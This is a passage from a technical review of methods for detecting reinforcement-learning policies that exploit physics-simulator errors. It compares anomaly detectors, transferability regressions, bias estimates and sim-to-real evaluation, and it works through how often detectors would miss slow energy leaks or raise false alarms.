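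Adding CUSUM to DEXTER, which detects unusual patterns in short windows of each state variable, also brought little overall benefit. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced both DEXTER and the combined version. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, adding CUSUM improved the AUC on HalfCheetah and Ant, but the average AUC stayed at about 0.90 and the average delay rose from 46 to 132 steps.

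*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) uses five networks to reconstruct the next state and raises an alarm when all five do badly. For altered dynamics, its AUC was 0.76 on LunarLander, compared with 0.65 for PEDM, and 0.81 on Ant, compared with 0.80. The networks are given the current state but not the action, so they learn what usually happens under one policy, and a policy that acted differently without exploiting the simulator could trigger an alarm. The paper also claims to guarantee a detection rate, but a threshold set only on normal data can limit false alarms without guaranteeing how many faults it will catch.

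*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses no dynamics model. Its detector computes the average of each run and its similarity to a summary of the training data. The detector matched or beat more complex ones with about 600 times less computation. Such summaries could easily miss an exploit like box surfing, which barely changed how far boxes moved.

These comparisons test the detection of broken sensors more than the detection of wrong physics. Three of the four faults behind the average AUC of 0.96 alter only the recorded observations, and the fourth is a stuck motor. The fault that most resembles an exploit changes the dynamics only when the agent takes a particular action, just as a collision bug matters only when a policy triggers it. In the first comparison, the best detector reached an AUC of 0.64 on this fault. In the second, the new detector reached about 0.90 in a simple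 video game, but no detector exceeded 0.65 on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm.

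## Predicting which behaviours will transfer from a few real trials

Each score described so far applies to a single transition and requires either a reference model or, as with DARC, a steady supply of real transitions. Evolutionary roboticists developed a method that needs far less data. They run a handful of complete behaviours on the robot and measure how much each one differs from its simulated version. They then train a model to predict that difference for behaviours they haven't run on the robot, without having to predict how the robot moves.

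### The transferability approach

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, call this the transferability approach. The quantity to predict is a controller's simulation-to-reality disparity D. For a walking robot, D could be the difference in the distance F that the robot covers, or the difference between the paths p that its centre follows:

D = |F_sim − F_real|

D = Σ_t ‖p_sim(t) − p_real(t)‖²

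Neither version of the disparity is signed, so a gait that works better on the robot than in the simulator also gets a high disparity. The signed difference F_sim − F_real would be more useful for detecting exploits, because an exploit scores higher in simulation than on the robot.

Measuring D takes a real trial, so engineers measure it for a few controllers and fit a regression to estimate it for the rest. Behaviour descriptors are a better input to the regression than the controller's parameters, because a small change in one parameter can turn a walk into a fall. The descriptors are numbers that summarise what the controller does in the simulator, such as the robot's average height. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, point out that most people can guess from watching a simulated gait whether it would work on a real robot,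 but would struggle to do so from a list of parameters.

An evolutionary algorithm then searches for controllers that combine a high simulated score with a low predicted disparity. These goals usually conflict, so the algorithm keeps every controller that no other controller beats on both. From time to time, it runs one controller from the population on the robot and uses the result to update the regression. At the end, engineers set a limit on predicted disparity and choose the controller with the best simulated score within that limit.

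### The quadruped study

Mouret and colleagues tested the approach on a small four-legged robot with eight motors, which they simulated in the Bullet physics engine. Each motor follows a sine wave of fixed frequency. Two parameters control the whole gait: the angle around which the motors swing and the size of the swing, both up to 75°. The score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

When the team evolved gaits in simulation alone, the best ones covered 1,294 mm on average over ten runs, but only 411 mm on the robot. The standard deviation on the robot was 425 mm, so some gaits must have transferred much better than others. The team blames slipping feet, which the engine's contact model doesn't reproduce accurately, and unstable gaits, in which small errors grow quickly.

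Because the gaits had only two parameters, the team could map the whole range. It ran 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator, and interpolated the rest. The simulated map has four main peaks, while the real one has a single important peak. In one corner of the map, gaits do very well in simulation but very badly on the robot. One simulated peak partly overlaps the real one, and many gaits there cover more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits.

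The transferability approach found gaits that worked in both worlds with about ten real trials. The team evolved 40 controllers for 200 generations and, every 20 generations, ran the controller that differed most from the others on the robot. The descriptors were the distance covered, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading, all from the simulator. Disparity was the difference between the simulated and real paths. For the regression, the team used inverse distance weighting, which averages the measured disparities and gives the most similar trials the most weight:

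D̂(b) = Σ_i w_i·D_i / Σ_i w_i

w_i = 1/‖b − b_i‖²

Here b contains the descriptors of the new gait, while b_i and D_i are the descriptors and disparity of trial i. (The exponent of 2 is a common choice.)

The team compared the approach with four alternatives:

| Method | Real trials | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution in simulation only | None before the final test | Large drop, from 1,294 to 411 mm |
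| Evolution in simulation, then local search on the robot | About 10 | Better than simulation only, but much worse than the transferability approach |
| Evolution directly on the robot | 20 | Worse than the transferability approach |
| Learned model of the real distance | About 10 | Better than simulation only, but not significantly better than evolution on the robot |
| Transferability approach | About 10 | Longest distance, and close to the simulated one |

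The transferability approach gave up some distance in return for gaits that the simulator predicts accurately. It did not find the best possible gait, which covers about 1,500 mm both in simulation and in reality. The team reports similar results from a second experiment, in which it evolved a neural network to steer a small wheeled robot through a T-shaped maze.

These results measure how well the search worked, and a search can succeed even with a poor regression. If the regression wrongly rejected four out of five good gaits, the search could still find one of the others. A detector with the same error rate would raise false alarms on 80% of policies that don't exploit the simulator. The team could have counted such errors from the two maps, but *Crossing the Reality Gap* gives no error rate.

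### Controllers with more parameters

Koos and colleagues applied the approach to a six-legged robot whose gait depends on 24 parameters with five possible values each, which makes about 6 × 10¹⁶ combinations. They damaged the robot, for instance by removing a leg, but left its simulator unchanged. The simulated robot could therefore push off with a leg that the real one no longer had, and the algorithm, T-Resilience, had to learn which gaits depended on that leg.

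Each run used 25 real trials of three seconds. The descriptors recorded which feet touched the ground at each time step in the simulator, and a support vector machine, a standard regression method, predicted the difference in distance. In all five damage cases, the resulting gaits were faster than the robot's ordinary gait. They covered median distances of 30 to 65 cm, while the ordinary gait covered at most 26 cm after damage.

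When the robot lost a hind leg, the approach produced gaits that were not significantly better than those from a simple local search on the robot. The robot tipped over in about half of the trials, and the program ignored those trials, which left only about a dozen for the regression. A detector should keep them, since a gait that works in the simulator but tips over the real robot is a clear case of disparity.

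Comparing simulation with reality also exposed errors in the real measurements. The robot used camera images to estimate how far it had travelled, and the local search found gaits that made this estimate far too high. T-Resilience avoided these gaits because the inflated estimate did not match the simulated distance.

*Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots* (2018) describes a similar method for a two-legged robot and a controller with 50 parameters. These tests used an accurate simulator in place of the real robot and a cruder simulator to guide the search. The crudest version simplified the gears and left out the boom that supports the robot. With this version, the search found a walking gait in about 90% of runs after 50 trials, compared with 70% for a search without a simulator. When the search also used a learned prediction of the mismatch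 between the two simulators, it succeeded in every run after 35 trials. When only the gears were simplified, the guided search succeeded in every run within 50 trials without that prediction.

### Whether failures are easier to learn than reality

Mouret and colleagues argue that learning where a simulator fails is easier than learning how a robot behaves in reality. A model that predicts how far a robot will walk must capture the physics of jointed bodies, which is too much to learn from a few trials. The simulator already contains most of that physics, and its failures may follow a simple rule. For example, simulated robots often jump unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a limit on height would reject those gaits. A limit on frequency could reject gaits too fast to simulate accurately.

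The argument is plausible where such a limit exists. For example, if every gait above a certain height fails and every gait below it works, each well-chosen trial halves the range where the limit can lie. Ten trials narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original size. By contrast, testing every combination of two values for each of 24 parameters would take nearly 17 million trials.

The quadruped results are weaker evidence for the argument than they appear. The models that learned the real distance directly did worse, but they had no simulator to build on, so the comparison mainly shows that a simulator and ten trials are better than ten trials alone. A fairer comparison would use the same trials to correct the simulator. Koos and colleagues tested such a method, which adjusts the simulated body until it moves like the real one. It found no working gait for a damaged robot, but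 it searched the corrected simulator with no penalty for disparity, so the gaits could exploit any remaining errors.

*Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity for morphology-in-the-loop flapping wing design* (2019) describes building evolved wing designs to measure the gap between simulation and reality. The gap did not grow steadily with complexity, so a single complexity cut-off would not separate the reliable designs from the others.

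The choice of descriptors also matters, because the regression makes the same prediction for any two behaviours with the same descriptors. A two-finger pinch that depends on the simulator's excess friction can lift a simulated object as high as a firm grasp. If the object's height is the only descriptor, the regression can't distinguish the two, however many real trials are run. Adding the number of fingers in contact as a descriptor might separate them. Engineers therefore have to guess what an exploit will look like before seeing it. This is harder when the controller is a large neural network than when it is a gait with two parameters, because the network can produce many more kinds of behaviour.

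Exploits unlike anything tried on the robot are even harder to predict. Suppose three trials had average heights of 10, 11 and 18 cm and disparities of 5, 7 and 90 cm. For a new gait at 17 cm, inverse distance weighting predicts a disparity of 86 cm, which is reasonable. For a gait that averages 60 cm because the engine keeps throwing the robot into the air, it predicts only 40 cm. All three trials are far from 60 cm, so the prediction moves towards their average disparity. The mismatch model in the biped study could miss such an exploit completely, because it predicts no mismatch until a trial shows otherwise.

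Unlike fitting a regression before the search begins, running real trials during the search gives some protection against exploits. T-Resilience picks its trials at random from the population, so if half the population uses an exploit, three trials have a seven in eight chance of including at least one controller that uses it. Testing the most unusual controller, as the quadruped team did, could find an exploit earlier, while it is still rare, but might miss it once it is common.

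### Estimating over-optimism without real trials

Muratore and colleagues estimate over-optimism without using the robot at all. Their target is the simulation optimisation bias b, the expected amount by which the best average return Ĵ_n over n random simulators exceeds the best true return. Nobody can compute b directly, because the true return is an average over infinitely many simulators. The team's training algorithm, SPOTA, instead estimates how much better a policy θ_c could have done on n simulators that it did not train on:

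Ĝ_n(θ_c) = max over θ of Ĵ_n(θ) − Ĵ_n(θ_c)

On average, this estimate equals the policy's true shortfall plus b. The shortfall can't be negative, so a low average estimate means b is also low.

SPOTA trains a candidate policy on a set of simulators with randomly chosen masses, friction coefficients and delays. It then trains several reference policies, each on a new random set, and compares them with the candidate on those new simulators. If the references do much better, the candidate has adapted too closely to its own set. SPOTA calculates an upper confidence limit for the difference in performance and repeats the process with more simulators until the limit is low enough.

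The researchers tested SPOTA on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in that simulator, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of the trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. SPOTA's policies mostly worked on the real machines, but so did policies from EPOpt, an earlier method that varies the simulator without estimating the bias. The experiment is therefore better evidence for varying the simulator than for the accuracy of SPOTA's bias estimate.

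The estimate also misses errors that every simulator shares. If a collision bug adds 50 points to every score, the candidate might score 150 and the references 152. The estimated shortfall is then 2 points, but the candidate would score only about 100 in reality. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the random simulators cover the real system, which nobody can guarantee. All the policies lost more performance on the cart than on the plate, and the team suspects the simulators left out effects such as wear on the cart's plastic gear.

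### Predicting real scores from simulated ones

More recent work combines simulated and real trials to estimate a policy's real success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy many times in simulation and add a small number of pairs, each with a real trial and a simulated copy of it. If Y_i and f_i are the real and simulated scores in pair i, and f_j are the scores in the other simulated runs, a simple version of the estimate is

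μ̂ = (1/N)·Σ_j f_j + (1/n)·Σ_i (Y_i − f_i)

The second term corrects the simulated average by the average difference in the n pairs. If a policy succeeds in 90% of simulated runs but does 30 percentage points worse on the robot in the paired trials, the estimate is 60%.

For someone checking for exploits, the correction is the more useful number because it measures how much the simulator overstates the policy's performance, without assuming how the simulator is wrong. It would include the effect of any exploit that occurs in the paired trials. However, it can't distinguish physics errors from other differences between simulation and reality, such as unrealistic camera images.

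The method reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by more than 25% when simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and by more than 20% at 0.59. When the correlation was close to zero, the method saved no trials. Simulation helps only if the differences Y_i − f_i vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

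Each policy needed at least 60 real trials, far more than the quadruped did. Choosing trials where the simulator is most likely to be wrong might reduce that number, but Badithela and colleagues leave this to future work. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes using learned models to choose the most informative real trials within a budget of 100. The aim is to estimate real performance across conditions such as table height, not to find the simulator's errors.

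Other studies test whether simulation ranks policies correctly. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), the simulated ranking of five policies matched the real one exactly, though every policy scored higher in simulation. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, though scores were slightly higher in simulation. For the learned simulator in *DreamFAR* (2026), the correlation was 0.71, but it comes from only six pairs of averages, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97.

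Simulated scores can also be too low. In *GSWorld* (2025), two kinds of policy trained only on real data succeeded in 50% and 55% of real trials on average, but in only 41% and 43.5% of simulated ones. In such a simulator, an exploit that raised the simulated score by ten percentage points could make it almost equal to the real score, so comparing the totals would not reveal the exploit.

The policies in *DreamFAR*, *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* and *GSWorld* learned by imitation, so their training never rewarded them for a high simulated score. The same correlations may not hold for policies optimised in the simulator. In Habitat, where agents could gain from sliding along walls, the correlation for success was only 0.18. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to improve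 real performance by optimising a simulated score. Its simulator generates many different scenes to make it harder to overfit to any one of them, but an error in the physics engine would affect every scene.

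## How far the reality gap limits detection

The reality gap limits the check to exploits that stand out from the variation among honest policies. Honest policies leave residuals too, because no simulator matches reality exactly. Every run the checker sees is simulated, so it has to recognise motion that is less realistic than what honest policies produce in the same simulator. That is easy for the block that leaves the floor at more than twice its landing speed. But assuming plausible numbers, a checker would miss about two in three slow energy leaks, and more than nine in ten of its alarms for them would be false.

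### Where the gap comes from

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) divides the sources of the reality gap into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. It distinguishes this gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's simulated and real scores. The performance gap can be small in a poor simulator if the policy is robust, and a small physics error can cause a large performance gap if the policy exploits it.

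The reality gap in dynamics includes rigid links that would bend or vibrate in reality, simplified contact, wrong values for friction or mass, and errors from integrating in discrete steps. Simulators also tend to leave out battery drain, wear and heat. For actuation, most simulators assume that motors respond instantly, and they omit the filters and current limits in a real robot's electronics. Differences in system design include delayed messages, safety stops that exist only on the real robot, and resets that place objects at exact positions with preset velocities.

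Perception errors matter less for this check. An unrealistic camera image can mislead a policy, but it leaves no residual if the log contains the simulator's true positions and velocities. Sensor noise in the real recordings still matters because it makes the reference model less certain.

Several of these sources leave residuals that look like an exploit's. The resemblances in the table are inferences from how each error works.

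| Source of the gap | Effect on an honest policy's residuals | Exploit it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical integration | Energy drifts a little at every step | Sims's twitching swimmers |
| Wrong friction value | Objects always slip too little, or always too much | Two-finger pinch |
| Ideal motors | Joints speed up too quickly | Jump that needs excess motor strength |
| Battery that never runs down | The simulated robot is too strong late in the run | Energy leak that starts late |
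| Simplified collision shapes | Objects touch too early or too late | False and absent contacts |
| Unrealistic resets | Objects start with a velocity that nothing explains | Can thrown out of a basket |
| Missing safety stop | The simulated robot carries on where the real one halts | Wall sliding |

The same integration and friction errors affect both exploits and policies that don't exploit the simulator. A policy that happens to move its limbs quickly gains spurious energy in the same way as one that has learned to twitch, so their residuals differ only in how much energy each gains.

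Some simulator errors affect every policy about equally, so engineers can measure that common part and subtract it. Others depend on how a policy moves the robot. A robot that takes many short steps makes more contacts than one that takes a few long ones, so it accumulates more contact error. Errors of this second kind limit detection because they vary even among policies that don't exploit the simulator.

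### The false-alarm calculation

The slow energy leak puts the simulated energy 0.5 standard deviations above the reference model's prediction at every step. The earlier calculation for this leak assumed that residuals from honest policies average zero. Suppose instead, for illustration, that honest policies also produce energies above the prediction, by 0.3 standard deviations on average, and that this offset varies from policy to policy with a standard deviation of 0.15. The leaking policy's offset of 0.5 includes this ordinary gap.

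Summing the residuals over 400 steps and dividing by √400 gives 20 times their average. A typical policy that doesn't exploit the simulator has an average residual of 0.3, so its result is 20 × 0.3 = 6, and a detector that doesn't account for the reality gap would flag it at six sigma.

Subtracting the honest average of 0.3 leaves the leaking policy 0.2 above normal. Chance variation between steps contributes 1/√400 = 0.05 to the uncertainty, and the differences between policies contribute 0.15. If both are normally distributed and the steps are independent, the leak stands out by

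0.2 / √(0.15² + 1/400) ≈ 1.3 standard deviations

Longer runs barely help because they shrink the 1/400 but not the 0.15. Each policy's offset stays the same however long it runs, so even an endless run would give only 0.2 / 0.15 ≈ 1.33.

A threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the mean for honest policies would flag 5% of them. If leaking policies vary as much as honest ones, the same threshold would flag about 35% of the leaking policies, or 38% if runs were endless.

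The share of flags that are right also depends on how common exploits are. If a fraction p of policies exploit the simulator, the check catches a fraction d of them, and it flags a fraction f of honest policies, then

share of flags that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

If 10 of 1,000 policies exploit the leak, the check catches three or four of them and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990. Only about 7% of the flagged policies then exploit the leak. Even if the check caught all ten, that share would rise to only about 17%.

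These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the leak added 0.5 to the ordinary offset, it would stand out by 3.2 standard deviations and the check would catch about 94% of leaks, but still only 16% of the flags would be correct. If half of all policies exploited the leak, 88% of the flags would be correct even with the weak detector. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it probably rises as engineers optimise harder in a faulty simulator.

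The block's exploit is much easier to detect. Its residual is about 17 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 for the legitimate bounce, so engineers can set a far stricter threshold. If one honest policy in 10,000 exceeded the threshold, a check of 1,000 policies would find all ten exploiters, and about one such check in ten would raise a false alarm. About 99% of the flagged policies would be exploiters. To confirm that rate directly, engineers would have to test about 30,000 honest policies without a false alarm, so in practice they would have to rely on the wide margin between 1.5 and 17.

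The calculation also implies that engineers need test runs from different honest policies. Repeated runs of one policy all share its offset, so they can't be used to measure the spread between policies. The surgical-robot detector's threshold came from 19 successful runs. To measure that spread with a sample of the same size, engineers would need runs from 19 different honest policies.

Zhou and colleagues measured how often their rule-based tool's flags were correct. Five robotics engineers judged video clips without knowing where each came from. On a task that involved placing a can in a basket, the engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. The tool had flagged about four in ten of one policy's episodes on that task. On two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26% and 30% of the flags the engineers checked were real errors.

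On RoboDojo, only 8 of the 62 flags for contacts less than 3 mm deep were correct. Dropping those flags raised the share of correct flags from 30% to 65%, but it also lost 29% of the real errors that had been flagged. These figures count every physics error, whether or not the policy gained from it, so the share of flags that identify an exploit would be lower.

### Why contact is the hard case

A falling block's velocity is easy to predict until the block hits the floor, when its velocity changes almost instantly. Near that moment, a small error in the measured height can cause a large error in the predicted velocity. Suppose the reference model can't predict whether the block will land just before or just after the end of a transition. The block's velocity at the end of the transition will be 2 m/s upwards if it has landed, or 4 m/s downwards if it hasn't. If both are equally likely, the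 mean is 1 m/s downwards and the standard deviation is 3 m/s.

The simulated rebound at 8.9 m/s is now 3.3 standard deviations from the prediction, down from 17. A model that predicts the two outcomes separately would do better, since 8.9 m/s is far from both.

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) tested how well three physics engines reproduce real impacts, using recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The researchers tuned the friction, stiffness and damping in each engine to match the recordings, then simulated each toss from its real starting state. In a tilt test, the friction coefficient was 0.18.

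| Engine | Average position error (share of cube width) | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |

No policy was exploiting anything here, so these errors directly measure the ordinary reality gap in contact. They are fairly optimistic, because the team tuned the engines on the same tosses it used to measure the errors.

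The rotation errors had a standard deviation of about 20°, which was larger than the mean error in Drake and Bullet. Most simulated tosses matched the real ones fairly well, but in a few the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two settled on different faces. A checker that compared whole trajectories would give these tosses very high scores even though they involved no exploit. Comparing one transition at a time prevents the errors from accumulating, but the transition that contains the impact remains hard to predict.

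Each engine reproduced the tosses best with a different friction coefficient, and Bullet's was twice the measured value. The tuned friction presumably compensated for other errors in the contact model. An agent that learned to grip objects in such a simulator could depend on friction that real objects don't have, even though the simulator predicts tosses well.

Acosta and colleagues also simulated the 50 ms around each landing for 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Drake and MuJoCo both matched the vertical speed of the robot's body closely. But when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet, the simulated body twisted more sharply than the real one. The team suspects this happens because the engines apply contact forces at single points, which can't resist twisting. Even for a policy that doesn't exploit the simulator, the size of the residual can therefore depend on which part of the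 foot lands first, and such differences between policies limit detection.

### Learning contact from data

A neural network trained on real data avoids the physics engines' simplifications but has trouble with sudden changes. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) tested this difficulty with a simulated cube on floors of three stiffnesses. They added noise of about a millimetre in position and a degree in orientation to the recorded motion, and trained a separate network for each floor.

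When predicting a third of a second of motion, networks trained on 5,000 tosses onto the stiffest floor made larger errors than networks trained on 50 tosses onto the softest. Stiff contact magnifies noise in the starting state, which explains part of the difference. To measure this effect, the team gave the same noisy states to the simulator that had generated the data. The simulator's errors accounted for only about half of the network's training error on the stiffest floor. The rest came from the learning method, which tends to fit a smooth curve where the true motion has a jump.

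More data did not solve the problem either. Increasing the training set from 50 to 5,000 tosses reduced the difference between training and test error more than a hundredfold on the softer floors, but less than tenfold on the stiffest. Real contact may be harder to learn, because even the stiffest floor was soft by real standards, with the cube sinking 12 mm into it.

Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, avoid the problem by learning something smoother. Their model learns the distance φ between each corner of a cube and the floor, along with the friction, and leaves the jump in velocity to a contact solver. The solver looks for a contact impulse λ that satisfies

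φ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0, φ·λ = 0

The surfaces can't overlap, they can push but not pull, and they push only when they touch. The team trained the model on recordings of real tosses and compared it with a network that predicts the contact impulse directly. In the direct network's predictions, the cubes sank into the table by more than 20% of their width on average, and more data hardly helped. In those of the ContactNets version built for flat-sided objects, they sank by just under 2% on average. Trained on 32 tosses, this version predicted position at least as well as the best direct network trained on 256, and it predicted rotation better.

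The way ContactNets trains suggests another implausibility score. For a recorded transition, it looks for the contact impulse that best explains the motion. In the simplest case, with one body and one surface, the loss is

L = min over λ ≥ 0 of [(F − λ)² + φ²·λ²]

where F is the impulse needed to explain the change in velocity and φ is the distance at the end of the step. For an upward impulse, the minimum is F²·φ²/(1 + φ²). This is zero if the body needed no push or ended the step in contact, and it grows if something pushed the body from a distance.

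The same formula could flag a simulated can that accelerates away from a basket wall it isn't touching. This use is hypothetical and would need a suitable weight on the distance term. The formula would also penalise real bounces, because a bouncing body has already left the surface by the end of the step. ContactNets assumes collisions without bounce, so it couldn't be used to judge whether a block rebounds too fast.

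### Variation in the real world

Even a perfect model can't exactly predict a single real contact. For *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed* (2016), Yu, Bauza and colleagues recorded a robot pushing objects across flat surfaces. According to MIT, the recordings vary the surface, the object's shape, the point of contact, and the direction, speed and acceleration of the push. *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, cites this work as evidence that pushes the robot's sensors and motors can't distinguish can still have different results.

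*A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (2017) describes an experiment in which the same push, repeated 2,000 times under tightly controlled conditions, left the object in a range of positions. The paper points out that this natural variation limits the accuracy of any model that predicts a single outcome. Bauza and Rodriguez therefore trained a model to predict both the expected result of a push and how much the results vary (*A probabilistic data-driven model for planar pushing*, 2017).

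A checker needs that second prediction to judge a residual. If identical real pushes differ by 3 mm, a simulated push that goes 1.5 mm too far is unremarkable. But the same excess in push after push would add up, as it does with the energy leak.

Impacts also leave a robot vibrating. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that the response just after an impact varies unpredictably each time the impact is repeated, which makes velocity measurements alone unsuitable for validating its simulated impacts. The paper instead measures how much feedback control the robot needs to follow the predicted motion. A checker could ignore the first few milliseconds after an impact and compare the velocities once they have settled. It would still catch the flying can, but could miss a glitch that the simulator corrects within those milliseconds.

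### States that nobody has recorded

Everything so far assumes that the real data include situations like the one under test. Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as an average difference D between the simulated and real dynamics:

G_dyn = E over (s, a) from the real system of D(p_sim(·|s,a) ‖ p_real(·|s,a))

The average covers only states and actions that occur on the real system. If an exploit occurs only in states that the real robot never reaches, it contributes nothing to G_dyn. A simulator could therefore have a tiny measured gap and still contain a serious exploit.

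Some of these states are missing because they are impossible, such as a cube partly inside a table, and others because nobody happened to record them. If a humanoid robot has only ever walked, its recordings contain neither cartwheels nor climbing a vertical wall. A reference model trained on them will make unreliable predictions about both, although a real robot might be able to do the cartwheel.

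Collecting more data helps only slowly because there are so many possible situations. An hour of recording at 50 Hz gives 180,000 transitions. If engineers described the state with just ten numbers and divided each into five ranges, there would be about 9.8 million combinations, and the recording could cover at most 2% of them. Most combinations never arise in ordinary use, but a policy optimized for a high score may reach some of them.

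A checker with only two answers would have to treat an unfamiliar transition as either an exploit or normal behaviour, without evidence for either. It needs a measure of coverage as well as an implausibility score, and the two together give three verdicts:

- outside the data: the real data contain too little that resembles this state and action, so the residual means nothing
- implausible: the data cover the state and action, and the score is above the threshold set from honest policies
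- within the gap: the data cover the state and action, and the score is below that threshold

The measure of coverage could be the distance to the nearest recorded transitions, the output of DARC's state-action classifier, or the disagreement within an ensemble.

Coverage should depend on the state and action but not on the next state. When PhysX throws a can out of a basket, the can starts almost at rest, which real recordings could easily cover. It then moves at 22 m/s, which they probably don't. If coverage also depended on the next state, the checker would classify the launch as outside the data and discard its best evidence. The same applies to a ramp that passes through a wall. Predictions are worthless once the ramp is inside the wall, but the step in which it enters starts from an ordinary position against the wall's surface.

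More generally, any run that starts in covered states and later leaves them must include a transition from a covered state to an uncovered one, and the checker can test that transition. This works well for sudden exploits, but a slow one may leave the covered states with a residual too small to notice. For example, a robot that gains 1% more energy with every stride could pass from recorded speeds to unrecorded ones without the checker flagging any transition.

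To assess a whole run, the checker can first combine the scores of the transitions covered by the data. If the combined score doesn't exceed the threshold, engineers can check how much of the run's reward came from transitions outside the data. A run that earned 90% of its reward there deserves a closer look even if every covered transition was normal.

Simple physical rules, such as the test for overlapping solids, can decide some cases that the data cannot. A cartwheel breaks no such rule, and the data will not cover it until somebody tests it. A result of "within the gap" does not show that a policy is free of exploits, since about 65% of the leaking policies would get the same result.

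### Declining to judge, with a guarantee

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a question related to how much evidence a checker should need before it judges a run. Their setting is robots and other agents that learn by imitating an expert. The agent has seen the expert's states and actions in one environment, but only the expert's states in a second environment with different dynamics. It may stop whenever it can't tell what the expert would do.

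The paper requires the agent to stop rarely in the first environment and, in the second, to do about as well as the expert until it stops. An agent that always stops trivially meets the second requirement but fails the first, while one that never stops trivially meets the first but fails the second.

The proposed algorithm, SeqRejectron, compares the agent's policy with several others that fit the expert's recorded actions equally well. The agent stops as soon as any of these "validators" disagrees with it. Few validators are needed. If K validators and one other policy are drawn at random from the same pool, then by symmetry the chance that the other policy disagrees with the agent before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). With 19 validators, that is at most 5%, regardless of the length of the run or the size of the pool. The paper uses this argument to prove that a suitable way of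 choosing validators exists even when the true expert could be any policy in the pool.

Judging a whole run also requires less data than judging each step separately. In the paper's analysis, the number of recorded runs the step-by-step method needs grows with the square of their length, a factor of 160,000 for 400 steps. SeqRejectron's requirement doesn't grow with length if the total penalty for mistakes in a run stays bounded.

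Exploit checking poses a similar problem. The checker has real transitions with known outcomes, but nobody knows the real outcomes of the simulated states and actions. The validators would be dynamics models that fit the real recordings equally well. If the recordings contain no collisions, one such model might predict that a robot stops at a wall, and another that the robot slides along it. Because they disagree, the checker would answer "outside the data" instead of relying on either prediction.

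The guarantee would not carry over unchanged. It limits how often the agent stops in familiar conditions, but a checker could still return no verdict on any simulated run if every run went beyond the real data. The main result also assumes that one of the candidate policies is exactly right, and no neural network models a real robot exactly. Goel and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually when this assumption fails. For policies that act partly at random, their method adds up small disagreements over the run instead of waiting for a single clear one, which is closer to what a checker would need for noisy dynamics.

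### Whether better simulators would help

Better simulators might reduce all these difficulties. In the energy-leak example, if engineers halved the spread between honest policies from 0.15 to 0.075 and nothing else changed, the check would catch 72% of leaks instead of 35%.

But a better simulator would probably reduce the exploitable errors as well. If every offset were half as large, honest policies would average 0.15 and the leaking policy 0.25. The difference between them would shrink along with the spread, and the check would catch about 30% of leaks, slightly fewer than before. The policy would gain less from the leak, which is a benefit, but detection improves only if the ordinary gap shrinks faster than the error the policy exploits.

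Repairing a specific error works better. When Zhou and colleagues ran new episodes with the corrected PhysX threshold, one policy's successes rose from 89 to 98 in 100 container-task episodes, and the number of episodes with an ejected object fell from 12 to zero. Its success rate on 39 other tasks hardly changed. However, someone has to find the error before it can be repaired this way.

More detailed physics can also make matters worse. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained four-legged robots to navigate buildings using two kinds of simulation. The detailed kind computed joint torques and contacts 240 times per second. The simple kind had no legs to control. Once per second, it moved the robot's body to its next position, or left it in place if it would have hit something.

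Policies trained in the simple simulation did better overall, even when tested in the detailed one. For the smallest robot in one simulator, they succeeded in 62.1% of episodes in the detailed simulation, compared with 24.2% for policies trained there. The team also ran five episodes with Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, in a real lobby. The policy trained in the simple simulation succeeded every time, while training in the detailed simulation led to success rates between 20% and 60%.

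Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The simple simulation was faster, giving policies about ten times as much practice in less than half the time, and policies trained in the detailed simulation adapted to inaccuracies in its physics. The best evidence for the second reason comes from moving policies between the two simulators, Habitat and iGibson, which both use the Bullet physics engine. For the same small robot, policies trained in Habitat's detailed simulation succeeded in 49.8% of episodes there but only 22.3% in iGibson's. The experiments don't fully separate the two reasons, and the team didn't look for individual exploits.

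A simpler simulator has fewer errors to exploit. If it doesn't model joint torques or contact forces, a policy can't gain energy from a missed contact or depend on motors that are too strong. But simplicity alone doesn't prevent exploits, because wall sliding appeared in a simple simulator of the same type. Truong and colleagues avoided this by making the robot stay put when it hit something.

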